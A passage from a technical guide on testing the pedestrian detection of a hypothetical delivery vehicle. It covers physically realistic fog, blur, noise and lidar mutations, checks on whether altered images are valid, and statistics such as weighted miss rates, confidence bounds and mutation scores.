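The invented delivery vehicle has to detect pedestrians at 20 metres in 100 metres of visibility. Real fog of this density leaves 86% of the contrast at 5 metres, 55% at 20 metres and 17% at 60 metres. A filter that blends the whole image with grey, like the one at the beginning, could be set to match the fog at 20 metres, but it would leave 55% at every distance. The test would then be too hard for near pedestrians and much too easy for distant ones.

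The flat filter is wrong even for a pedestrian at 20 metres, because the background is usually further away than she is. Suppose visibility is 100 metres, the fog has a brightness of 220, and the wall behind her has a brightness of 160 and is 50 metres from the camera. The fog changes the wall to 207 and a dark jacket from 60 to 132, a difference of 75 levels. The flat filter treats the wall as if it were also 20 metres away, so it understates the difference as 55. For a light coat, the filter overstates the difference. Fog changes the coat from 200 to 209, only 2 levels from the wall, which makes it almost invisible, but the flat filter leaves a difference of 22. A detector could therefore find her in the filtered image but miss her in real fog.

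These sums treat pixel values as proportional to light, which they aren't in ordinary image files. The program has to convert them to amounts of light, add the fog and convert them back. For a jacket with a pixel value of 60 and a wall with a value of 160, both at 20 metres, fog added with the usual conversion reduces the difference from 100 to 31. Without the conversion, the difference only falls to 55, so the fog is too mild.

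The maker's recordings also contain no distances. On a flat road, geometry can supply some of them. With a level camera 1.2 metres above the ground and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point on the road $d$ metres away appears $1200/d$ pixels below the horizon, which is 60 pixels at 20 metres. This works for the road and for anyone standing on it, but distances to walls and trees have to come from a second sensor or a network that estimates them from the image. A moderate error does little harm. If the estimate is 24 metres instead of 20, the program leaves 49% of the contrast instead of 55%. Errors along outlines are worse because they can leave a thin rim of clear street around a foggy pedestrian, which could help the detector find her.

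### Lens blur and sensor noise

Real lenses blur an image more towards the edges, while a plain Gaussian blur smooths it evenly. Kamann and Rother (2020), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, compared the two on networks that assign a class to every pixel of a street scene. For the realistic version, they used an optical design program to calculate how three lenses would spread a point of light. The networks are now of historical interest, but the comparison illustrates a common trap. The scores are the average IoU over all classes, in per cent:

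| Network | Clean images | Calculated lens blur | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xception-71 | 78.6 | 76.4 | 60.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.6 | 74.8 | 57.7 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 72.0 | 70.5 | 49.1 |

Kamann and Rother didn't match the strengths of the two blurs, so their results don't show that Gaussian blur exaggerates the problem. The lens blur may simply have been weaker. A fair comparison of the blurs' shapes would need a Gaussian blur that spreads light as far on average as the lens blur does. The figures do suggest that a lens in good order lowers such networks' scores by only about two points, and that heavy Gaussian blur is better suited to imitating a fault such as lost focus.

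For the delivery vehicle, the position of the blur in the image also matters. A pedestrian stepping off the kerb first appears near the edge, where the lens is least sharp. An even blur matched to the centre of the image would make the test too easy near the edge.

Kamann and Rother also made a noise model in which dark pixels are noisier than bright ones, as in real cameras. Xception-71 scored 50.2 with this noise and 14.9 with ordinary Gaussian noise, though again the two were not matched in strength. The difference in pattern matters for a pedestrian detector because a dark coat in deep shadow gets the most noise.

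A fuller physical model starts from the camera's design. The Natural Robustness Toolkit can vary the focal length, aperture, pixel size and the share of arriving photons that the chip converts into electrical charge, as its *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* explains. The maker could use it to compare two cameras before buying either, if the camera manufacturers supply these figures.

### Adding and removing objects

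The mutations described so far change neither the street nor the labels. A *semantic mutation* changes what is in the scene and updates the label to match. The maker might use one to place a pedestrian exactly 20 metres ahead on every street in its recordings.

Woodlief, Elbaum and Sullivan (2022), in *Semantic Image Fuzzing of AI Perception Systems*, did this with cars and people from Cityscapes, whose street photographs have a class for every pixel. Their program cuts out a car that nothing else covers and pastes it into another photograph at the same pixel position. Before accepting the result, it makes three checks:

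- The lines of the road must converge in the same quarter of both photographs, so that the perspective roughly matches.
- The lower left corner of the car must be on the road.
- The car and the patch of street that it covers must have similar brightness, to within about 2%.

Making such an image took about 0.6 seconds, whereas labelling every pixel of a new Cityscapes photograph by hand took more than 90 minutes on average.

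The checks let through cars that were too small for their surroundings, a car on top of someone walking a dog, and bright reflections under a cloudy sky, and the program never adds shadows. Requiring the road lines to meet in the same quarter is particularly lax, because the horizon can still be at quite different heights. If the maker pastes in an 85-pixel adult with her feet 40 pixels below the horizon instead of 60, her position would imply that she is 30 metres away and 2.55 metres tall. A better rule is that, with the camera 1.2 metres above a flat road, a 1.7-metre adult must be 1.42 times as tall in pixels as the distance from the horizon to her feet.

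Removing an object is harder, since the program has to generate whatever was behind it. When Woodlief and colleagues tried to remove a car from a photograph, the result had smears and odd lighting, and the right label for the generated area was unknown. Recolouring a car was easy, but it also turned the brake lights blue.

They ran five networks on 150,000 altered images and found 1,210 cases in which a network's score fell by at least one percentage point. Added cars caused 877 of these, added people 280 and new colours 53. They then inspected the images behind the larger drops and a tenth of the rest, and counted an image as impossible if any of the three researchers thought so. For drops of 1 to 5 points, between 11% and 43% of the apparent failures came from impossible images, depending on the network. For drops of 5 to 10 points, the range was 0% to 75%.

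These rates are high partly because the researchers looked only at failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 altered images are impossible, and the detector fails on 10 of those and on 10 of the 980 valid images. The impossible images are then 2% of the set but half of the reported failures. A maker should therefore look at every image that caused a failure before sending developers to fix it. That is practical here, since only 884 of the 150,000 images caused a drop for any network.

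### Generative image models

With a generative image model, the tester describes the change in words. This allows changes that no filter could make, such as dressing a pedestrian in a carnival costume or covering the pavement with wet leaves. But the model produces a whole new image, so anything else in the street may change too.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *How Multi-Modal LLMs Reshape Visual Deep Learning Testing?*, measured how often this goes wrong. They had 20 doctoral students score altered images from 0 to 5 on whether the intended change had happened, whether everything else had stayed the same, and whether the picture as a whole made sense. One task was to make it snow in street photographs. Four of the methods used models that accept both text and images, and the conventional one transferred snow between street scenes:

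| Method | Snow appeared | Everything else stayed | Picture made sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional snow transfer | 4.2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| LLaVA | 4.3 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4V | 3.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| CogVLM | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| InstP2P | 0.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

InstP2P scores highest in the last two columns because it usually returned the photograph unchanged. A detector would easily pass a snow test built from those images. The conventional method produced snow but altered the rest of the street so much that the original labels were no longer reliable. Wang and colleagues regard any score above 2 as satisfactory, including GPT-4V's 2.1, but that threshold is lenient if the labels have to remain correct.

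None of the four models could rotate a picture, and they scored at most 1.2 for raising the contrast, compared with 4.9 for a plain filter. All four date from 2023 or earlier, so newer models will probably do better, but there is no reason to use one for edits that simple arithmetic does perfectly.

*DILLEMA* (2025), which combines a language model with an image generator, reports better results. People confirmed that 299 of 300 altered images still showed the original object. In its driving scenes, roads were preserved in 98.9% of the usable answers and vehicles in all of them, but pedestrians in only 84.6%. The pedestrian figure is based on 13 answers, two of which reported a missing pedestrian, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere between 55% and 98%. Even at 98%, the generator would erase 2% of the pedestrians, so a perfect detector would only just reach the 98% required for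 the delivery vehicle.

Generated changes are also hard to strengthen gradually. These models build an image from a long list of numbers. In *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) point out that a small step in those numbers can alter the picture drastically or change several properties at once. They reorganise the numbers so that each direction changes only one property, and does so gradually. Without a method like this, a tester can ask for "more snow" but can't find the amount at which the detector starts to fail.

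### Lidar points

If the vehicle has a lidar, the mutations have to work on a cloud of points, each with a position and a brightness. The tester can move, delete or add points, but the result must still fit the geometry of the laser. For example, a program that inserts a pedestrian must also delete the points behind her, because the laser can't pass through her.

A lidar makes small errors even when nothing is wrong with it. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, tested whether errors that small can affect a detector. For the sensor they studied, one document gives an accuracy of 5 centimetres and another 2 centimetres. They chose the stricter figure, moved points at random by no more than 2 centimetres in 3,769 recorded scenes, and ran five detectors. The table shows how much the number of detected obstacles changed, along with the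 effect of two other mutations:

| Detector | Points moved by up to 2 cm | One point in 10,000 removed | 60% of each obstacle's points removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 17.5% | 0.1% | 23.5% |
| PointPillar | 9.6% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Apollo | 6.5% | 2.5% | 20.1% |
| Voxel RCNN (cars only) | 4.9% | 0% | 15.0% |
| TED (cars only) | 0% | 0% | 9.8% |

Only the first column of figures concerns the sensor's distance error. Removing 60% of the points imitates a white obstacle turning black. Pham and colleagues took that percentage from earlier work because they found no better measurements.

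The 17.5% is alarming for errors too small to see in a picture of the points, but it doesn't mean that the detector missed one in six obstacles entirely. A car counted as detected only if the detector's box had an IoU of at least 0.7 with the true one. The average IoU was between 0.7 and 0.8 before the mutation, so a slight shift could push many boxes below the limit. The recordings also contained the sensor's own error, and adding a second error of the same size makes the total about 1.4 times as large, although that is still within the 5 centimetres that the more lenient document allows. A better test would move each point only along the laser beam, since that is the direction in which a lidar measures distance.

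Pham and colleagues then estimated the effect on *trajectory prediction*, the software that predicts where other road users will go next. They took position errors from the detector in Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and added them to correct positions, rather than running the altered scenes through a complete vehicle. With Trajectron++, a research predictor, typical predictions shifted by less than 16 centimetres. In the worst 1% of cases, errors in every third frame grew to as much as 2.5 times their original size. Repeating a single old position, as might happen when a frame is lost, shifted predictions far more, by an average of about 1.8 metres in one direction and 1 metre in the other.

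Apollo's own predictor seemed much more fragile. An error of 6 centimetres to the side and 2 centimetres along the road changed a predicted path by an average of 11 metres in the direction of travel. That figure is hard to believe, and the predictor results are much less reliable than those for the detectors. The same error in every frame doesn't change how fast an obstacle appears to move, and an error of several metres from the same list changed the path by only 0.18 metres. The simulation had just one scenario, with a single other car, so something in the set-up may have caused the large values.

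### Choosing the severity

If the maker measures a mutation in a physical unit, such as metres of visibility, it can compare a test directly with the requirement or with a weather record. For motion blur, it can calculate the length of the smear from the vehicle's turning rate and the exposure time. If the vehicle turns at 30 degrees per second and the exposure lasts 10 milliseconds, the camera turns by 0.3 degrees, which smears the image by about 5 pixels. At dusk, with an exposure of 30 milliseconds, the smear is about 16 pixels long, or almost half the width of an adult at 20 metres.

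Equal steps in visibility don't have equal effects. Reducing visibility from 400 to 300 metres lowers the contrast remaining at 20 metres from 86% to 82%, while reducing it from 150 to 50 metres lowers that contrast from 67% to 30%. The maker should therefore place most of its fog levels near the limit of 100 metres, with a few below it to test whether the vehicle stops.

The data sheet is the best source for faults inside a sensor, but it may give either a maximum error or a typical one, and the two documents for the lidar above differ by a factor of 2.5. Data sheets also describe new sensors at stated temperatures, so the maker should measure a few sensors that have been in service for a year.

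Mud on the lens has no unit or data sheet, and testers often set its strength by eye, as Lambertenghi and colleagues did for their driving tests. The maker can reduce the guesswork by photographing a test chart through some dirty lenses from the fleet and adjusting the mutation until it blurs and covers the chart to the same degree. Experiments with human viewers can set an upper limit on the strength, but they have the drawbacks described earlier.

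Whichever method the maker uses, it should report the settings and not just "level 3", because developers decide what that level means separately for each mutation. Averages over the levels can also mislead. In the study by Kamann and Rother, the averages for noise cover only the three mildest levels, while the other averages cover every available level. A reader who compares them without noticing this will underestimate the effect of noise.

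Adjusting all mutations until they change the pixels equally doesn't solve the problem either. A small patch of mud can hide a pedestrian even though it changes fewer pixels than a slight dimming of the whole image, which hides nobody. Wang and colleagues used a filter based on pixel change when they compared how many errors different mutations caused, which is reasonable for a rough comparison.

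### Mutations in combination

The order in which blur and noise are applied can make a large difference. Suppose a tester adds noise with a typical size of 10 grey levels and then blurs the image by replacing each pixel with the average of a block of nine. The noise shrinks to about 3 levels. If the tester blurs first, as the lens does, the noise stays at 10, and the same two settings produce an image that is much harder for the detector.

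Even with the steps in the right order, a program that adds noise after motion blur reproduces the real noise only if it calculates the noise from the blurred light. Blur and noise arise together while the shutter is open, and the random variation in the light grows with the square root of the number of photons. If a small reflector sends 10,000 photons to one pixel, the noise is about 100 photons, or 1%. If movement spreads the same light over ten pixels, each receives 1,000 photons with noise of about 32, or 3%.

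Blur and noise also have a common cause, low light. As the light fades, the camera lengthens the exposure, which adds motion blur, and amplifies the signal, which makes the noise visible. In bright sunshine it needs to do neither. A tester who varies blur and noise independently will therefore create combinations that this camera never produces.

The fog formula fades noise even when the tester has added none, because the recording already contains the camera's own. Suppose a pedestrian differs from her background by 100 levels and the noise is 4 levels, a ratio of 25. With $t$ = 0.3, the formula leaves a difference of 30 and noise of 1.2, which is still a ratio of 25. A detector that stretches the contrast of its input could undo most of this fog. In a real camera, the noise would still be about 4 levels and the ratio only 7.5. After adding the fog, the program should therefore add back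 about 3.8 levels of noise. (Independent noise adds up by squares, and $1.2^2 + 3.8^2 \approx 4^2$.)

The maker also cannot add up the losses from separate tests. According to NRTK, the joint effect of changing several settings at once may differ from the sum of the individual effects. In the invented example, fog alone might make the detector miss 20 more pedestrians out of 1,000, and lens dirt alone 30 more. Together they could make it miss 200 more, if the confidence scores for many pedestrians stay just above the threshold in either condition alone but fall below it when both are present. Pham and colleagues applied only one mutation at a time, so their results may understate the combined effect of several small lidar errors. The maker should at least test combinations with a common cause or season, such as lens dirt and low winter sun.

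### Checking validity

Before the maker believes a result, it has to check that the altered images are fair tests. For each image, it checks that the intended change happened, that everything else stayed the same, that such an image could occur in use, and that a person can still determine the right answer.

The validity check that needs the most attention depends on how the mutation was built. A filter or a fog formula leaves the original label true, but an image generator may have removed the pedestrian. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, define a valid input as one to which a human can confidently assign a label from the task. This definition is sensible for pictures of digits, but for a vehicle it would exclude every image in which thick fog hides a pedestrian, even though the vehicle has to stop in those cases.

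Their experiment shows how often generated tests go wrong. They ran five generators on handwritten digits, photographed house numbers and ImageNet photographs, and kept only images that a network had misread. Two people then judged each image, 220 people in all. Two automatic checks judged the images as well, and accepted 84% of them. The automatic verdict agreed with the human one in 78% of cases, but this average conceals some spectacular failures:

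| Generator and images | Automatic checks accepted | People accepted | Label still correct, of those people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0–1% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet photographs | 100% | 60% | 83% |

Sinvad's house numbers looked convincing, but most no longer showed the original number. For example, a "5" had become a "1", and the test recorded an error when the network correctly read it as a "1". Across all five generators, only 38% of the valid house numbers kept their label. The samples were small, with 100 images per generator for digits and house numbers and 20 for ImageNet. The 60% in the last row means 6 out of 10 photographs, because the two judges disagreed about the other 10. All the tests involved naming what is in a picture, and the rates apply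 to failures that a program had searched for, so they can't be applied to a fog filter.

The weakness of the automatic checks does carry over to the delivery vehicle. Both checks compress an image with a network trained on ordinary examples, rebuild it, and reject the original if the copy is poor, so in effect they measure how familiar the image is. This is why they rejected digits on a slightly grey background, which people read easily, and accepted meaningless photographs made of familiar textures. A similar check trained on the vehicle's clear recordings might well reject the foggy images and keep the ones in which the fog program had failed.

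Other automatic measures have done no better. Wang and colleagues tried two standard realism scores on images from their four models and got contradictory rankings. A measure of how well an image matches a description gave all four models nearly the same score for putting glasses on a dog, although human scores ranged from 2.4 to 4.2. Woodlief and colleagues trained a network on more than 48,000 images to reject impossible ones. It learned to tell altered photographs from originals, but not possible alterations from impossible ones.

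The most promising approach keeps people involved. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) combines several measures of how an image differs from its original and uses *active learning*, in which a program selects examples for a person to label and is then trained on those labels. On average, this method judged validity at least 12.9% more accurately than the methods it was compared with. The maker would still have to measure how many invalid images such a program accepts when checking the maker's own mutations.

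For the delivery vehicle, a mixture of simple measurements and human checks is probably enough. A program can confirm that the fog has reduced the contrast at 20 metres to the intended 55%, which catches images that came out unchanged. It can also compare the outlines in the altered and original images to catch anything that has moved or appeared. To check whether the altered images could occur, people can look at them mixed with real photographs of fog and mark any that seem wrong. Whether a detector behaves the same way on both is tested separately, in the comparison with real weather. Someone who hasn't seen the originals can then draw boxes around the pedestrians. If that person finds nobody in an image, the case belongs in the test of whether the vehicle stops.

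If people check a random sample of 300 images and find none invalid, the maker can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the images are invalid. The check takes 50 minutes at ten seconds per image. This accuracy matters because the requirement leaves little room for error. Suppose the detector actually finds 98.5% of pedestrians, but 2% of the test cases are invalid and count as misses. The measured result is then 96.5%, so the detector fails the test even though it meets the requirement.

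The sample has to include images the detector passed as well as images it failed. If the maker checks only the failures and deletes the invalid ones, every correction raises the score, and an image in which the fog never appeared still counts as a success.

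## Running the test and calculating the result

The maker of the hypothetical delivery vehicle has built its mutations and checked that the altered images are fair. It must now choose which combinations of image, mutation and severity to run, and how to summarize thousands of hits and misses in a few figures. Depending on these choices, the same detector can appear to miss 3%, 12% or 75% of pedestrians, and only one of those figures is an estimate of how often it will fail on the road.

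### Sweep, sample or search

In a *fixed sweep*, the tester applies every mutation at every chosen severity to every image, as ImageNet-C does. The tester can repeat the sweep exactly on the next version of the detector, which makes it the best choice for comparing versions. The results support claims such as "with 200 metres of visibility, the detector found 70% of the pedestrians in these recordings". They don't show how often the detector will fail in use, because the sweep tests thick fog on as many images as a slightly dirty lens, regardless of how common each is.

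Sweeps also take much longer when mutations are combined. Four mutations, each either absent or at one of five severities, form 6⁴ = 1,296 conditions. With 1,000 images and a detector that handles ten images per second, the sweep takes 36 hours, and with six mutations it would take 54 days.

With *random sampling*, the tester draws each case with the probability it has in actual use. If fog makes up 1% of driving, each test case has a 1% chance of being foggy. The share of failures then estimates the failure rate in use, if the probabilities are right and the mutations resemble the real conditions. But most of the computing goes into easy cases, and fog hardly appears.

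The tester can instead draw fog more often than it occurs and correct for this afterwards, a method called *importance sampling*. Each case counts with the weight

$$w = \frac{p}{q}$$

where $p$ is its probability in use and $q$ its probability in the test. Suppose half of 1,000 cases are foggy, and the detector misses 100 of the 500 pedestrians in fog and 13 of the 500 in other conditions. The raw miss rate is 11.3%. But a foggy case has a weight of only 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and any other case has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The weighted number of misses is 100 × 0.02 + 13 × 1.98 = 27.7 in 1,000, or 2.8%.

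In a *search*, a program uses the results so far to choose the next case. For example, if adding a little glare lowers the detector's confidence in a pedestrian from 0.92 to 0.80, the program might move the glare closer to her and continue until the detector misses her. A search can find harmful combinations that nobody would have put in a sweep.

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks that are easy to confuse. If $x$ is a disturbance, $f(x)$ what then happens, and $\psi$ the set of safe outcomes, the tasks are:

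- *Falsification*: find any $x$ for which $f(x) \notin \psi$.
- *Most-likely failure analysis*: among all such $x$, find the one with the highest probability $p(x)$ in use.
- *Failure probability estimation*: calculate $P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbb{1}\{f(x) \notin \psi\}]$, the average of an indicator that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with $x$ drawn as it occurs in use.

A plain search carries out the first task, or the second if it takes probabilities into account. It proves that a failure exists, and developers can reproduce that failure and try to fix it, but it does not measure the failure rate. If 150 of 200 attempts end in a miss, the 75% only reflects how quickly the program reached a bad region and how long it stayed there. A search also does not find all the weaknesses. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent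 Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one. If the program finds a miss in low sun, the tester should block off that region and search again.

A search for failures can yield a failure rate if it tracks probabilities throughout. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, did this for a neural network that detects runways from an approaching aircraft. They varied the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway, and generated a simulated image for each combination. After every batch of tests, they fitted a statistical model that predicts the chance of a missed runway for combinations they hadn't tried. They chose the next tests where the model was least certain, along the predicted boundary between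 success and failure, and inside the predicted failure region, where they favored likely approaches. They then calculated the failure rate from the model, which is much faster to run than the simulator and the network.

Moss and colleagues report that the method gave more accurate estimates than other methods, with orders of magnitude fewer tests. In 2023 they were using it to support the certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft. Because the failure rate is calculated from the fitted model, the estimate misses any small pocket of failures between the tested points that the model doesn't predict. With two settings, the tests can cover the space densely enough to make this unlikely, but a street scene has many more settings, including fog, dirt, sun and a pedestrian's position.

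Whatever the method, the maker should keep hard cases found by search separate from the test set it uses to track progress. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) added difficult images to the test sets for a stop-sign recogniser and a program that finds railway tracks. Measured performance fell in both cases, which they count as a success because the new images had exposed weaknesses. If the delivery vehicle's miss rate rises from 3% to 5% after such images are added, the harder test set may explain the increase even if the detector hasn't changed.

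### Averages over mutations

The best-known summary score is the *mean corruption error* (mCE) of Hendrycks and Dietterich. For each corruption $c$, they add up a network's error rates $E$ over the five severities $s$ and divide by the same sum for the old network AlexNet. They then average over the 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c$$

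If a network's error rates in fog are 30, 35, 40, 50 and 65%, and AlexNet's are 50, 55, 65, 75 and 85%, the network's corruption error for fog is 220/330, or 67%. Lower is better, and AlexNet always scores 100%. ResNet-50 had an mCE of 76.7%. SqueezeNet, a very small network, made slightly fewer errors than AlexNet on clean photographs but had an mCE of 104.4%, partly because it made a third more errors than AlexNet on JPEG compression.

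Dividing by AlexNet's error is meant to stop hard corruptions from dominating the average, but it makes each corruption's weight depend on an outdated network. Suppose AlexNet's average error is 90% for one corruption and 60% for another. If a new network's error falls by 9 percentage points on both, its score falls by 10 points for the first corruption and 15 for the second.

A low mCE can also simply come from a low error rate on clean images. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative version, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing:

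$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s}\left(E_{s,c} - E_{\text{clean}}\right)}{\sum_{s}\left(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\right)}$$

For object detection, Michaelis and colleagues dropped the baseline network. They average the performance $P$, usually average precision, over all $N_c$ corruptions and $N_s$ severities, and then divide by performance on clean images:

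$$\mathrm{mPC} = \frac{1}{N_c N_s}\sum_{c}\sum_{s} P_{c,s}, \qquad \mathrm{rPC} = \frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

The second figure, the share of clean performance that the system keeps under the mutations, is easy to understand but also easy to misuse. Suppose the delivery vehicle's detector finds 99% of pedestrians in clear weather and an average of 88% under the mutations. It keeps 88/99, or 89%, of its clean performance, even though the share of pedestrians it misses has risen from 1% to 12%. A detector that finds 95% in clear weather and 86% under the mutations keeps 91%, a higher ratio, but it misses more pedestrians in both conditions. The maker should therefore always report the clean result beside the ratio.

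### The worst case and the point of failure

An average over mutations can hide a very high miss rate for one of them, so the maker also needs the *worst case*, the highest miss rate for any single mutation. Chance can inflate this figure when there are many mutations and few images. Suppose ten mutations all have a true miss rate of 10%, and the maker tests each on 100 independent pedestrians. The measured rates will typically vary by about 3 points, and the highest of the ten will average about 14.6%. The maker should rerun the worst mutation on fresh recordings before quoting its miss rate.

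A more useful figure for developers is the severity at which the detector first fails the requirement. The delivery vehicle's requirement is 98% down to 100 metres of visibility, and the maker might measure the following:

| Visibility | Pedestrians found by 20 m | Loss compared with clear weather (99%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 98.8% | 0.2 points |
| 400 m | 98.2% | 0.8 points |
| 300 m | 92% | 7 points |
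| 200 m | 70% | 29 points |
| 100 m | 41% | 58 points |

The detector first fails somewhere between 400 and 300 metres. The maker can test 350 metres next and keep halving the interval, but it should still run all the milder levels, since some mutations do more damage at a low setting than at a higher one. Given this result, either the developers have to improve the detector until it copes with 100 metres, or the maker has to narrow the operational design domain and have the vehicle stop much earlier. An average miss rate of 20% over the five levels would not have shown how far away the limit is.

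### Weighting by expected use

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions *at their real-world frequency*, but their score counts all 15 corruptions equally. That is understandable for a public benchmark, because frost is common for some cameras and unknown to others. The maker of the delivery vehicle has an operational profile from its own records, so it can calculate the weighted failure rate:

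$$R = \sum_i w_i\, m_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of driving time in condition $i$, and $m_i$ is the miss rate in that condition, meaning the share of pedestrians not found by 20 metres. (In clear weather this is 1%, much lower than the 10% that the detector missed in the original recordings, because those include many distant pedestrians.) The table shows the results, and what would happen if developers halved the misses in one condition at a time:

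| Condition | Share of driving | Miss rate | Contribution to weighted rate | Unweighted mean after halving | Weighted rate after halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 80% | 1% | 0.80 points | 12% | 2.3% |
| Low sun | 8% | 10% | 0.80 points | 10.75% | 2.3% |
| Droplets | 7% | 6% | 0.42 points | 11.25% | 2.5% |
| Lens dirt | 4% | 12% | 0.48 points | 10.5% | 2.5% |
| Fog | 1% | 20% | 0.20 points | 9.5% | 2.6% |

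The unweighted mean miss rate over the four mutations is 12%, and the weighted rate is 2.7%. A team that wants to lower the unweighted mean should work on fog, because halving the misses there lowers it to 9.5%, compared with 10.75% for low sun. On the road, though, fog would be the least useful of the five conditions to improve, counting clear weather. Among the four mutations, halving the misses in low sun would help most, lowering the weighted rate to 2.3%, compared with 2.6% for fog. Halving the misses in clear weather would lower the weighted rate by the same amount as low sun, but it wouldn't change the unweighted mean, which excludes clear weather.

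If the maker weights by encounters with pedestrians instead of driving time, and these encounters are twice as frequent in low sun, the rate is 3.2% and low sun accounts for almost half of the misses. This strengthens the case for working on low sun first and weakens the case for fog.

The worst case is worth reporting because the weighted rate can hide a failure in fog. If the detector found nobody in fog, the weighted rate would rise only from 2.7% to 3.5%. A careless software update could therefore remove the detector's entire ability to see in fog, and the maker could mistake the change for ordinary variation. The 800 clear hours also do nothing to protect people crossing the road on a foggy morning. Each of them has a 20% risk of being missed, ten times what the requirement allows.

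The profile may also be wrong. If fog takes up 12% of driving one November instead of 1%, and clear weather takes up that much less, the weighted rate is 4.8%. The maker should therefore publish the miss rate for every condition, clearly mark the worst one, and use the weighted rate to estimate total misses and set priorities.

### How many cases the test really contains

Suppose the detector misses none of 300 pedestrians. Its true miss rate is probably not zero. If the rate were $p$ and the cases were independent, the chance of seeing no misses would be $(1-p)^{300}$. This chance falls to 5% at a miss rate of about 1%:

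$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01$$

The maker can then say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. If a test of a different size also produces no misses, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.

To show that a detector meets the 98% requirement, a test needs 149 independent pedestrians with no misses, or 236 with one miss. Such a small test is risky for the maker, because a detector that really finds 98.5% of pedestrians meets the requirement but has only about an 11% chance of detecting all 149. If the 98.2% measured at 400 metres of visibility comes from 9 misses among 500 pedestrians, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.1%, so the test doesn't show that the detector meets the requirement even in this light fog.

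The weighted rate is also uncertain. With 300 independent pedestrians in each of the five conditions, the 2.7% could be between roughly 1.7% and 3.7%. Most of that uncertainty comes from clear weather, where a small error in the miss rate is multiplied by 80%. Testing ten times as many pedestrians in clear weather would narrow the range to between 2.2% and 3.2% and require no new mutations.

All these sums assume independent cases, and images from the same video clip are anything but independent. If the detector misses a woman in a dark coat in front of a dark hedge, it will probably miss her again a tenth of a second later. For clips of $m$ frames with a correlation of $\rho$ between the results within a clip, $n$ frames are worth

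$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The maker might have 3,000 frames from 100 clips of 30, with a correlation of 0.5. The denominator is 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5, so the 3,000 frames are worth about 194. If the detector makes no mistake in any of them, the upper limit on the miss rate is therefore about 1.5%, and not the 0.1% that 3,000 independent frames would give. (This is approximate, and since results without any misses contain no information about the correlation, the 0.5 has to come from earlier tests.)

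Longer clips hardly help. With 300 frames per clip instead of 30, the maker would have 30,000 frames, equivalent to only 199 independent ones. Adding another 100 clips of 30 frames would instead double the original number of independent frames to 387. More clips from the same street or afternoon would also add little, because they share the same light and often the same parked cars.

Mutating one image many times doesn't add scenes. Applying ImageNet-C's 75 alterations to the maker's 1,000 images produces 75,000 images, but they show the same streets and the same 2,000 pedestrians. If none of those pedestrians uses a wheelchair, the 75,000 images contain no information about wheelchair users. A report should therefore give the number of separate clips, places and people as well as the number of altered images, which overstates the evidence when given alone.

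Using the same pedestrians twice lets the maker measure more precisely how much a mutation changes the result. Suppose the detector misses 50 of 1,000 independent pedestrians in clear images and 70 in the foggy copies. With two different groups of people, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.1 points and could easily be due to chance. With the same people, only those whose result changed affect the difference. If the detector misses 30 people in fog whom it found in the clear images, and finds 10 whom it had missed, the standard error is about 0.6 points and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A requirement that fog raise the miss rate by at most one percentage point is therefore easier to test on altered copies than on separate recordings of real fog.

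### Grading the test with planted faults

If a test finds no problems, the detector may be good or the test may be weak. To find out which, the maker can plant faults in the vehicle's software and run the test again. Here, a "mutant" is a faulty version of the software, not an altered image. A mutant is *killed* if it makes at least one test fail; otherwise it *survives*.

Suppose the maker plants 50 faults in the delivery vehicle's image-processing and detection code, and the tests kill 45. One of the five survivors deletes every detection within 50 pixels of the left edge. It survives because no recording shows a pedestrian there, so the maker has found a gap in the tests that matters for people stepping off the kerb. Another swaps the left and right halves of the output, and it survives because the pass rule counts pedestrians but ignores their positions. The maker has to correct that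 rule, because new images wouldn't help.

Some surviving mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, if a fault scrambles the order of the detections but the next step sorts them, the output doesn't change. These are called *equivalent* mutants, and the maker should leave them out of the score. If two of the five survivors are equivalent, the score is 45 out of 48, or 94%, instead of 45 out of 50, or 90%. No general method can identify every equivalent mutant, so someone has to inspect the survivors.

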